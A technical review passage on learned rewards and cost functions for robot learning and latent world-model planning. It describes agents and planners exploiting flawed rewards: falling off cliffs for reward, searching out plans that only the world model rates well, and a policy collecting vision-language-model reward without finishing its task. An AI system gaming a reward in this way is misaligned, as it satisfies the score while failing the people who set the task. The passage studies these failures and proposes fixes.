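If the closest an agent has been to a target is 6 blocks and it moves to 4 blocks away, it earns a reward of 2. It can't earn that reward again by stepping back and returning. The distance comes from simulated laser measurements, which a camera alone can't supply.

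### Leaving the starting image behind

Instead of a baseline sentence, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the first image of the episode. Their score is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × cos(image, goal sentence) − 0.3 × cos(image, first image)

The second term rewards the robot for making the scene look different from the start. This helps when the goal similarity barely changes, but it also rewards irrelevant changes. If the robot knocks a cube off the table and lowers the similarity to the first image from 1 to 0.8, the score rises by 0.06. A real step towards the goal that raises the text similarity by 0.02 adds only 0.014. The benchmark below couldn't reveal this weakness because all its images came from successful episodes.

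Zhang and colleagues took images from six episodes across five robot tasks, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive images (72%). It rose from the first image to the last in all six episodes, but at every step in only two. With a slower method, in which a vision-language model first described each image in words, the score rose in at most 12 of the 18 steps.

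The score worked best when the scene changed visibly, such as when a drawer opened. It was weaker for inserting a peg, which was only about 7 pixels wide in CLIP's input. The whole peg could fit inside one of the encoder's 32-by-32-pixel patches, so sliding it a little further in could barely change the embedding.

The researchers then added the score to an existing hand-designed reward and trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target. It learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-designed reward alone. Because the hand-designed reward was still present, the experiment doesn't test whether a robot trained only on the CLIP score would have reached the target or only changed its surroundings.

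## Planning toward a goal image

Failures are easier to diagnose in a latent planner than in a trained policy, because researchers can replace the score, the predictions or the search without changing the rest. Nearly all the studies that do this are 2026 preprints, and most use between 12 and 200 simulated episodes per task.

### One planning cycle

Push-T is a simulated task in which an agent has to push a T-shaped block into the pose shown in a goal picture. LeWM turns the current view and the goal picture into embeddings of 192 numbers each, then plans with the cross-entropy search described earlier, drawing 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. Each candidate has five groups of five actions, 25 steps in total, and the predictor outputs one embedding per group. The search scores each plan using only the last embedding. The agent then carries out the resulting plan and plans again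 from a new picture of the scene.

Other systems follow the same cycle with different components. DINO-WM keeps a DINOv2 encoder frozen and predicts the embeddings of individual image patches. JEPA-WM's model for Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark, also uses patch embeddings from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. V-JEPA 2-AC starts with V-JEPA 2, Meta's video encoder, and adds a predictor that takes robot actions as input.

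LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together, so training could eliminate the predictor's errors by giving every picture the same embedding. LeWM avoids this by pushing its embeddings towards a bell-curve distribution. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that this rule doesn't specify which physical facts the embedding should keep or how much each should count in the distance between embeddings.

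The cycle works well for nearby goals. Liu and colleagues list published success rates for goals 25 steps away, with 50 steps allowed. The table includes PLDM, another world model trained from recordings.

| System | Two-Room (pass through a doorway) | Reacher (move a jointed arm) | Push-T | Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
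| LeWM | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |

Success drops quickly for more distant goals. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, LeWM solved 89% of Push-T problems when the goal was 25 steps away, 41% at 50, 17% at 100 and 5% at 150, even though the step limit grew with the distance. The agent often moved to its position in the goal image but left the block behind.

### The arm outweighs the object

Sakib and colleagues measured how much an image distance depends on the robot and how much on the object. They used nine Meta-World tasks that involve an object, such as opening a drawer, and placed the arm and the object independently in 30 configurations per task. They then computed the following ratio:

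ratio = (distance caused by moving only the hand 5 cm) / (distance caused by leaving only the object off target by its success threshold)

A ratio above 1 means that correcting a 5 cm hand error improves the score more than finishing the task does. The table gives the range of median ratios across the nine tasks.

| Image distance | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | about 2 to 14 |
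| CLIP | 1.0 on sliding a plate, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

The ratios would be smaller for a hand movement of less than 5 cm. But the pattern held for encoders trained on pictures, captions and video, so switching to another encoder of the same general type is unlikely to remove it.

The likely cause is that the distance sums changes over the whole image. Suppose moving the hand changes 40 patches by one unit each, and leaving the object off target changes 5 patches by one unit each. The hand then counts eight times as much, even though the encoder captures both changes equally well. In real start and goal frames, the robot's patches filled about half the image but contributed 72% to 79% of the squared distance.

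A linear readout of the same frozen DINOv2 features located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, accurate enough to tell success from failure. The patch features therefore still contained the object's position, and the problem was how the distance combined them.

### Why exact predictions matter

In the test by Sakib and colleagues, JEPA-WM's planner solved 0 of 72 episodes, 12 from each of six object tasks, even with an exact copy of the simulator in place of its world model. Wrong predictions therefore couldn't have caused the failures. The same set-up solved every episode of closing a drawer and nearly every episode of a task that only required reaching around a wall, so it wasn't simply broken.

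Even with an exact simulator, a planner can fail because its search doesn't find a plan that reaches the goal. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the true dynamics, kept the same cost function and search budget, and describes a planner that still can't find such a plan among the vast number of possible ones. Sakib's planner could have had the same difficulty. However, when Sakib and colleagues replaced its cost function with one that follows the object, success on the six tasks rose from zero to 68%. The original cost function must therefore explain a large part of the initial failure.

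With exact predictions, a planner can only exploit the score. With a learned predictor, it can also exploit the predictions.

### Plans that exploit the world model's errors

A planner keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost. A plan's predicted cost can be low because the plan works, or because the world model's errors make the plan look better than it is. Suppose one plan in 2,000 has a large error of this kind. If the planner drew every plan independently, its first 300 plans would include at least one such plan 14% of the time, and 9,000 plans would include one 99% of the time. Once the planner finds one, it also draws its next candidates from similar plans.

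Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round of the search. On 148 problems in Wall, a task in which DINO-WM steers an agent through a door between two rooms, the plan's success rate was 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the cost of the frames the simulator actually reached began to rise after round 11. If the encoder's distance had been the only problem, the predicted and real costs would have fallen together.

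The researchers also counted how many problems the search solved and then lost. A problem counts as solved if the plan from any round reaches the goal, and as lost if the final plan doesn't. The table gives six of their thirteen combinations, all with the cross-entropy method.

| World model | Task | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 122 | 64 | 52% |
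| LeWM | Reacher | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| LeWM | Cube | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWM | Two-Room | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 46 | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68%, and the other six lost at most 8%, so the effect is common but depends heavily on the model and task. The Wall results for DINO-WM are also due to position labels in its released training data that disagree with the images, which the bad plans exploited. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, it reached 82%.

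These tests ran a single search without replanning. A robot that takes a new picture after each plan has a chance to recover, so the loss over a full episode may be smaller.

### Why the errors are hard to spot

A world model's average accuracy gives little warning of planning failures, because developers usually measure it on recorded behaviour rather than on the actions the planner considers. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) explains that the search evaluates action sequences unlike those in the training data, and that errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead to reach distant goals. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), the optimizer can lower the predicted cost while moving away from the recorded actions.

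A more relevant test compares plans that start from the same state. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) restores a simulator to one state, runs several action sequences from it and measures the physical result of each. It then subtracts the smallest physical error in the group from the physical error of the plan with the lowest predicted cost. For example, if the chosen plan leaves a cube 6 cm from its target and the best plan would have left it 1 cm away, the planner's choice added 5 cm of error.

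Tian and colleagues tested whether a score could identify bad plans without running them. They measured how often a score rated a randomly chosen bad plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. The result for predicted cost was 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Checking whether the predicted final embedding was unusual did no better, because the bad plans ended in embeddings similar to those of ordinary training images.

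Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the share on Cube stayed at 16%. Only 3% of Cube actions were outside that range before the limit, so the bad plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences the model mispredicted.

The researchers' repair checks whether a plan's actions agree with the states the model predicts for them. They train a small network to estimate the movement between two consecutive embeddings. DINO-WM and LeWM predict one embedding per block of five actions, and different blocks can lead to the same place. For example, moving 1 cm five times ends in the same place as moving 5 cm once and then waiting. The two embeddings can therefore reveal the total movement but not the individual actions, so the check compares totals. If a plan's actions add up to 8 cm of movement but the network estimates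 3 cm from the predicted embeddings, the planner adds a penalty for the 5 cm mismatch.

This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Cube with replanning, the success rate rose from 70% to 81%. The check compares a plan with the model's own predictions, so it can't correct an encoder that gives a real failure too good a score.

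### Losing direction far from the goal

A score can also fail by ranking the next move no better than chance. Earlier maze tests of LeWM showed this six moves from the goal, where one move is a block of five steps. Sakib and colleagues repeated the tests with raw pixels, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2. The six image distances picked the better of two neighbouring states 85% to 98% of the time when one move from the goal, but only 52% to 65% of the time when six moves away.

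Distance in raw pixels stopped indicating the direction to the goal about as fast as distance in the trained encoders' embeddings, and training LeWM for ten epochs instead of one barely helped. The researchers conclude that the problem comes from comparing two whole images when walls and corridors separate the places they show.

A simple model shows what this does to a planner. Suppose each decision moves the agent s moves, towards the goal with probability p and away from it otherwise. Over T decisions, its expected progress is T × s × (2p − 1). To cover a distance D on average, it needs

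p > 1/2 + D / (2sT)

For a goal 200 steps away in the maze, Sakib and colleagues give a distance of D = 34, a movement of s = 5 per decision and T = 16 decisions. The fraction of decisions that end closer to the goal, p, therefore has to exceed 0.71. Only 48% of LeWM's decisions ended closer to the goal, and it solved 13% of the episodes.

### The ball on the other side of the wall

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* describes an example from DotWall, where a ball must roll to a goal that may be in a neighbouring room, reachable only through a doorway. The researchers drew the ball at each permitted position, encoded the picture and used its distance from the encoded goal picture as the cost. They used no world model, so prediction errors couldn't affect the result. The cost was sometimes low when the ball was just across the wall from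 the goal, because the two pictures look alike, even though the ball still had a long way to travel.

With this cost, the planner solved 21 of 25 problems in which the ball started in the goal's room and 6 of 25 in which it started in the other room. The planner solved 4 of the 23 problems in which the wall blocked the straight path to the goal.

The position across the wall can mislead a planner, but it isn't a false goal, because the ball has a lower cost on the goal itself. Suppose the cost is 2 across the wall, 6 at the doorway and 0 at the goal. A planner that looks only as far as the doorway leaves the ball where it is, since every plan it considers raises the cost. A planner that can look past the doorway finds the lower cost at the goal and moves the ball there. In the hand-and-object example, by contrast, a failure with the hand in place could have a lower cost than a success with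 the hand elsewhere, so looking further ahead wouldn't correct the ranking.

Distance to the goal can guide a planner poorly even when the encoder isn't flawed. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner the real simulator and scored its plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. On sixteen Meta-World tasks, using plans five steps long, the planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. This happens for the same reason as at the doorway, because a gripper may first have to move away from its final position to pick something up.

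At twenty steps, the learned world model did almost as well as the simulator, with a 40% success rate. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the distance at which it could rank actions reliably, but longer plans did. For distant goals, planning as far as the goal raised success from 30% to 47%, and supplying nearby targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

### Nearby targets on a recorded route

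Sakib and colleagues gave JEPA-WM's planner a nearer target on the six object tasks it had failed completely. They kept the exact simulator, the search and the cost function, but replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration. The planner then solved 65 of 72 episodes, with half solved on the pushing task and 59 of 60 on the other five.

The cost still gave more weight to the arm than to the object, but this no longer did much harm because the arm's position was again useful evidence of progress. The arm moves the object throughout the demonstration, so a planner that copies the arm's pose from slightly later tends to move the object too.

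The 65 successes are an upper limit on the performance of a usable system. The targets came from the test episode's own demonstration, so the planner in effect received the solution one piece at a time. It also used the exact simulator.

Graph Anchors, the method Sakib and colleagues propose, finds such targets in the world model's existing training data. It builds a graph from every fifth recorded frame, linking consecutive frames of the same recording and frames from different recordings whose embeddings are very close. This uses embedding distance only at short range, where it works. The planner finds the shortest route to the goal on this graph and aims at a point a few moves ahead. It scores a plan by its closest approach to that point, so the agent doesn't have to stop there.

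For pushing, the route matters as much as the distance, because a link between recordings can shift the block by 22 pixels without a push to move it. The "contact" setting therefore counts each such link as three moves and chooses closer targets, which keeps the route on continuous recorded pushes.

| Task and distance to the goal | LeWM | Graph Anchors, navigation setting | Graph Anchors, contact setting |
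|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 200 steps | 13% | 85% | 94% |
| Two-Room, 75 steps | 31% | 93% | 100% |
| Push-T, 150 steps | 5% | 30% | 71% |
| Reacher, 150 steps | 60% | 68% | 54% |

Most entries average three sets of 50 problems. A version that still aimed at the final goal reached only 28% on the medium maze, even with twice the usual horizon and more than three times the samples, so search effort doesn't explain the improvement on the mazes.

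The method needs recordings that cover the route, and someone has to choose the right setting. On a larger maze with goals 400 steps away, the navigation setting succeeded 87% of the time, or 76% after the researchers retrained the world model with the same code and data. The contact setting succeeded only 13% of the time on the retrained model, because its small moves used up the step limit. On Cube at 150 steps, the contact setting raised success from 19% to 39%. In many of the remaining failures, the arm never touched the cube, and a recorded route can't supply a precise grasp.

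### Costs learned from the planner's attempts

Another repair keeps the final goal but changes the score. Sakib and colleagues trained a small network on frozen DINOv2 features from states the planner had visited. The network scores how close the hand is to the object before contact and how close the object is to its goal afterwards. The visited states include the kind of failure the planner produces, which recordings of successful behaviour leave out.

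With exact predictions, average success on the six object tasks rose from 0% to 56% after one round of this training and to 68% after two. However, successful drawer openings fell from 10 of 12 episodes after the first round to 3 of 12 after the second.

When the researchers replaced the simulator with the learned predictor again, the success rate fell back to nearly zero. They explain that the predicted embeddings don't capture the fine details of contact between the hand and the object. Correcting the score made little difference while the predictions stayed wrong, so a developer who tested only the full system might have discarded a useful score.

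The DotWall researchers also learned a cost, but without specifying what counts as progress. They trained a small adapter that changes each patch embedding before the planner compares it with the goal's. The training uses pairs of frames from attempts that reached the goal, and a margin loss like FuRL's teaches the adapter to give the later frame a lower cost than the earlier one.

Attempts that start far from the goal rarely succeed at first, so the researchers began with starting positions close to it, where the original cost works. They fitted the adapter, moved the starts further out and repeated this until the starts covered the whole space. They also took pairs from failed attempts, ranked by how close they came to a successful route.

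On 50 problems with new goals in each environment, the adapter raised the number solved from 27 to 49 in DotWall (54% to 98%) and from 41 to 48 in a U-shaped maze (82% to 96%). In DotWall, it solved every problem that the original cost function had solved. Both runs used the same encoder, world model and planner settings, so the improvement came from the cost function.

The researchers then moved the wall and doorway without refitting the adapter. They compared pairs of positions across the wall from the goal. The original cost ranked the position with the shorter route first in 48.5% of pairs, and the adapted cost did so in 77.1%. In these new layouts, they tested only the ranking, not whether the planner reached the goal.

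Both tasks require covering only a ball's two coordinates. If 30 starting values per coordinate are enough, that takes 900 starting positions, while a hand and an object on a table, with four coordinates in total, would take 810,000. The DotWall adapter already took 6,121 attempts, each with a signal of whether the ball had reached the goal.

The order of frames may also be a weak training signal for manipulation. Sakib and colleagues tested TEMPO, a learned cost function that estimates how much time separates a state from the goal. Its estimates mostly reflected the arm's travel time, and planning with it solved none of the six object tasks.

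### Embeddings built from objects

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the planner compares, rather than learning a new cost on top of patches. Its system summarizes a scene as 16 "slots", each an embedding of some content, with a mask showing where that content appears in the image. The slots stay fixed during an attempt, and the world model predicts how the masks will move.

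Object masks allow a cost that measures how far an object has to move. Suppose an object covers 4 patches and its predicted position doesn't overlap its goal position. Comparing the masks patch by patch finds 8 differing patches whether the object is 3 patches away or 6. The new cost, based on optimal transport, adds up the squared distance each part of the mask has to move, which gives 4 × 9 = 36 at 3 patches and 4 × 36 = 144 at 6. The cost therefore falls when the planner moves the object from 6 patches away to 3. The full version also lets parts of a mask appear or vanish with a penalty, since one object may hide another.

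Wen and colleagues tested this on 108 simulated robot-arm problems, each with up to two goal pictures for successive stages. The baseline used patches from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's encoder. An intermediate version kept those patches and their cost function but used the new predictor, which looks up relevant past movements instead of using only the most recent ones.

| System | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | Total |
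|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 patches | 13 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 38 of 108 |
| The same, with the new predictor | 16 of 18 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 63 of 108 |
| Slot-JEPA | 18 of 18 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 93 of 108 |

The new predictor accounts for 25 of the 55 additional successes. The other 30 came with the slots and the new cost together. The researchers also guided the patch-based systems, but not Slot-JEPA, with the target's true position until the hand was within 30 cm of it.

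In a separate comparison that removed only the transport cost and kept the slots, success fell from 18 of 18 to 16 of 18 at reaching and from 92% to 82% at Push-T. Reaching was the only robot-arm task in this comparison, so the results don't show how much the transport cost contributed to placing objects.

Slot-JEPA's cost followed the hand's distance from its goal much more closely than the patch cost did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.41 for one of the fixed cameras. But this correlation concerns only the hand, and the patch distances in Meta-World also responded strongly to the hand and little to the object. Repeating Sakib's ratio test with slots would show whether the object now counts for more. Training does not guarantee one slot per object, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot may merge several. If a gripper and the cup it is meant to lift share a slot,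 the gripper's mask could still outweigh the cup's.

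## Rewards that accept unfinished or out-of-order behaviour

The planners discussed so far compared one predicted view with one goal picture. For some instructions, such as switching off a machine before repairing it, no single view can confirm that the agent did what was asked, so the reward has to compare the instruction with a whole stretch of an episode. This creates new false positives, because an episode can resemble the instruction even if it contains only the first of the requested actions, or all of them in the wrong order.

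### Rewarding an agent for following a walkthrough

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied such rewards in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has to collect keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. In the Minigrid task, the agent has to touch several objects in different rooms in a set order. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the agent had to survive and mine a diamond. The games themselves rarely give rewards, so the researchers gave the agent a walkthrough (97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge) and added a reward for following the current instruction.

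This reward was the cosine similarity between the instruction's embedding and an embedding of the agent's behaviour. The Pixl2R reward model uses only the latest frame, while a variant of the ELLM method uses a recent stretch of the episode. With both, the agent moved on to the next instruction once its total reward for the current one reached 2. It could therefore get past an instruction without carrying it out, for instance through four views that each scored 0.5.

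Game graphics look little like web photographs, so the researchers fine-tuned their encoders on expert play. They used 80,000 pairs of clips and instructions for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge, with corrupted pairs as negative examples. X-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, was trained on captioned videos, but only 21% of the Crafter clips it accepted were correct, compared with 98% for CLIP. The researchers used CLIP for the rest of the study.

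They then tested the reward models on pairs that no longer matched:

- They played a clip backwards.
- They negated the instruction, as in "do not climb the ladder".
- They joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side.
- They joined two clips and their instructions, then cut off half of one side.

The models still gave these pairs high scores. The result for negated instructions fits CLIP's poor results on negation benchmarks.

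During training, agents collected rewards across large areas of the map, not just where they had completed an instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, they earned reward for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat the easiest movement that earned reward, such as walking in one direction, instead of attempting actions that needed good timing.

The researchers compared these agents with agents that received only an exploration reward, which is given for reaching unfamiliar views regardless of the instructions. The scores below combine an agent's success rates on the individual subtasks.

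| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Latest frame plus exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Recent frames plus exploration | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did worse with the similarity reward than with no added reward. Adding it to the exploration reward in Minigrid cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge are small because the agents had only 8 million frames in a game that takes about a billion to master, so all of them were still near the start. The Crafter result is partly due to the walkthrough, since a fixed list of instructions doesn't help an agent respond to a zombie attack.

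A reward model whose accepted clips were 98% correct could still mislead an agent badly, partly because that percentage depends on how many successes the test contains. Suppose a model accepts 97% of successes and 1% of failures. If half the test clips are successes, 99% of the clips it accepts are correct. If only one clip in 1,000 is a success, as might happen early in training, about 9% are. An optimizer lowers that share further by seeking out the failures that the model accepts.

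### False rewards against missing rewards

Rewards for intermediate steps ought to speed up learning. When a game gives a reward only at the end, early training resembles a random walk, which takes time proportional to the square of the distance. Splitting a distance D into four equal parts therefore cuts the expected time from D² to 4 × (D/4)², a quarter as much. Huang and colleagues argue that an instruction reward can lose this advantage by rewarding the wrong behaviour, and that this does more harm than failing to reward the right behaviour.

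They treat the instruction reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the reward still to come from state s. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could actually get from s. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9 per step, a state 5 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.59 and a state 15 steps away about 0.21. An agent that has skipped an instruction may look 5 steps from the goal when it's really 15 away, because it has to go back. In that case h(s) is about 0.59 but V*(s) is about 0.21.

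Cheng and colleagues had shown in 2021 how much a learner can lose by relying on a heuristic. Part of the loss comes from the heuristic itself, and their limit on this part is proportional to the sum of two terms:

- the discounted total of V*(s) − h(s) along the best policy's path
- the discounted total of h(s) − Ṽ*(s) along the learner's own path

Here Ṽ* is the best achievable value when the reward includes the heuristic. Underestimates raise the first total, but only along a fixed path, and at worst they give the learner no help. Overestimates raise the second total, which depends on where the learner goes. This total can keep growing because training draws the learner towards overrated states.

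This makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because the argument compares upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't have to mean a higher loss. The argument also assumes that reaching certain states is enough to show that the agent has carried out an instruction, an assumption that Huang and colleagues acknowledge some readers may find too strong.

There is a further gap. The second total is guaranteed to be harmless only if the heuristic never promises more than it predicts one step later:

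max over actions of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected h(next state) ] ≥ h(s)

A missing reward can also break this condition. Suppose state A is one step from B, B is one step from the goal, and the only route from A to the goal goes through B. With a discount of 0.9, the true values are 0.81 for A and 0.9 for B. If h gives B a value of 0 but is correct everywhere else, the best prediction from A is at most 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, which is less than 0.81. The proof therefore applies better to a heuristic that is consistently too low than to one that occasionally misses a success.

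The experimental evidence is more direct. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers replaced the encoder with simulated rewards computed from the agent's true position, so they could control the kind of error. All the agents in the table received an exploration reward. The last column is the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

| Instruction reward | Reached the exit | Area under the curve |
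|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Exact | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept trying to follow the last one, to walk left to the door, without having fetched the key. Carrying out every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but the agent got stuck on the easy part. Rewarding the agent for being near the targets also made falling off a cliff look worthwhile, since the fall could bring it close to one of them.

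Huang and colleagues treat the agent without an instruction reward as one whose every success goes unrewarded, and by that comparison false positives clearly did more damage. However, this agent still had a strong exploration reward. Without either reward, the same learner never reached the exit, while with only an exact instruction reward it reached 100% success. Missing rewards can therefore do serious damage when nothing else guides the agent.

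A separate test varied the amount of error, either by removing a percentage of the rewarded states or by adding a small reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. False positives from the added rewards again lowered the final score more, but the two percentages aren't equivalent because a map has far more locations than rewarded targets. The researchers note that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partial success sometimes helps exploration.

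### A one-time reward with a threshold

Huang and colleagues' fix, BiMI (binary mutual information), rewards each instruction only once, and only if the similarity score passes a threshold q. They choose q from the scores of correct pairs, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. The method's guarantee limits missed successes, but it sets no fixed limit on how many failures an optimizer can get accepted.

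The other part of BiMI lowers the reward for instructions that the model accepts too often. Let f be the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score for an instruction passed the threshold. The reward is

r = max(1 − f, 0) if the score is at least q, and 0 otherwise

If "climb the ladder" passes at 40% of all steps, including many where the agent is nowhere near a ladder, its reward drops to 0.6. An instruction that passes at 2% of steps still has a reward of 0.98.

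Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved on the original similarity reward by 67% for the latest-frame model and 22% for the recent-frames model. Comparing it with exploration alone is a stricter test, and these are the results for the latest-frame model.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI only | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
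| BiMI plus exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI clearly helped exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid it mostly stopped the instruction reward from hurting performance, and in Crafter the agent still did better without instructions. Penalizing frequent signals also had a drawback in Crafter, where an agent must drink repeatedly to survive. The one-time threshold without the frequency penalty scored 10.7 there, compared with 8.0 for the full method.

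### Asking a model whether the robot has finished

Many newer reward models use a vision-language model to answer a question about frames from an episode, instead of comparing embeddings. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answer 1 if a robot had completed its task and 0 if it hadn't, and used the answer as the reward. Because this reward isn't an embedding distance, the geometry of cosine similarity doesn't explain its errors, but an optimizer can still exploit them.

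In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The researchers queried the model at every step and used its outputs as rewards to train a policy. The policy collected more reward as training went on but never completed the task. Before training, the model had accepted 5.3% of unfinished clips from demonstrations of this task and 0.6% of finished ones, so an unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one.

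Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the question before training starts. It needs a few recorded demonstrations, three per task in simulation, with a label at each step for whether the robot has finished. Cutting a demonstration of T steps at every step gives T clips, most of them unfinished. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current wording, its error rates and five clips that the reward model misjudged, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

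score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight reflects the view that false positives matter most, but it also means that a wording that makes the model answer 0 to everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times, with 100 steps each, and kept the best result. The table gives the percentage of clips that the reward model accepted.

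| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The zeros come from the same clips that guided the search, so they don't show how well the wording would work on new failures. The unfinished clips all come from attempts that later succeeded, but a policy in training can fail in ways that no successful demonstration contains.

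Even so, the rewritten questions helped in training, where the researchers queried the model only at the end of each episode, partly to save computation. The new questions raised success by up to 40% on four Meta-World tasks, and on pushing a mug under a coffee machine the policy came close to one trained on the ground-truth reward. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original question and about the same as with a hand-defined success check.

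Some of the new questions describe the scene oddly. One calls a blue stick red, and another, for closing a box, requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table. The mug question requires a green dot near the coffee machine's spout, which probably marks the target in the simulator. Such details may fit the demonstrations better than the task, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the wording could overfit if the scene's appearance changes. Training a model to judge robots isn't guaranteed to fix the problem either, since Luo and colleagues found more wrong-object failures after training with two such models, Robometer and RoboReward.

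### Training a classifier on the robot's own attempts

An older repair is to correct the reward as the robot's behaviour changes, as the human judges did in Christiano and colleagues' work. It starts with a success classifier, a network that learns from example images to estimate the probability that the robot has finished. If the classifier's training stops before the robot's begins, the robot can exploit its errors just as it can exploit those of a fixed encoder.

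Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, kept training the classifier alongside the policy. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program stores the states it visits.
2. The classifier learns to tell the user's examples of success from those visited states.
3. The policy learns from the updated classifier's reward.

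Suppose training uses equal numbers of examples and visited states. Let e(s) be how common a state is among the success examples and v(s) how common it is among the visited ones. The best possible classifier then outputs

D(s) = e(s) / (e(s) + v(s))

A hand hovering in front of a ball never occurs among the examples. Once the robot starts visiting that pose, the classifier's output for it therefore falls towards 0, and the pose no longer earns a high reward.

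In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier, 0.64 metres with VICE, and 1.61 metres with a ground-truth reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. VICE probably did better than the ground-truth reward because its reward changes gradually, which gives the robot some direction. We can't tell from these distances whether the fixed classifier failed because the robot exploited it or because it gave no useful signal.

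VICE needed a lot of data, including 10,000 success examples for one pushing task. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, made it practical on a real arm by reusing stored experience and asking a person for occasional labels. At regular intervals, the program shows the person the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, because the policy seeks out highly rated states and only those can be false positives. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of worked less well.

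Each task began with 80 success images and used 25 to 75 questions over 1.5 to 4 hours of robot time. The table gives success over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE plus questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

In the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a reward based only on the hand's distance from its final position. The arm moved straight there without draping the cloth, much as the latent planners moved the arm and left the object behind.

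VICE treats every visited state as a failure, including real successes. When the robot reaches a successful state as often as that state appears among the examples, D falls to 1/2, and it keeps falling if the robot goes there more often. VICE also treats a success unlike any of the examples, such as a book in a slot that no example shows, the same as a failure. To correct for this, VICE includes the policy's action probabilities in the classifier. In theory, this recovers the true probability of success once training has converged, but a robot that trains for a few hours may not reach convergence. Singh and colleagues' questions help because each confirmed success joins the examples, though the same image also stays among the negatives.

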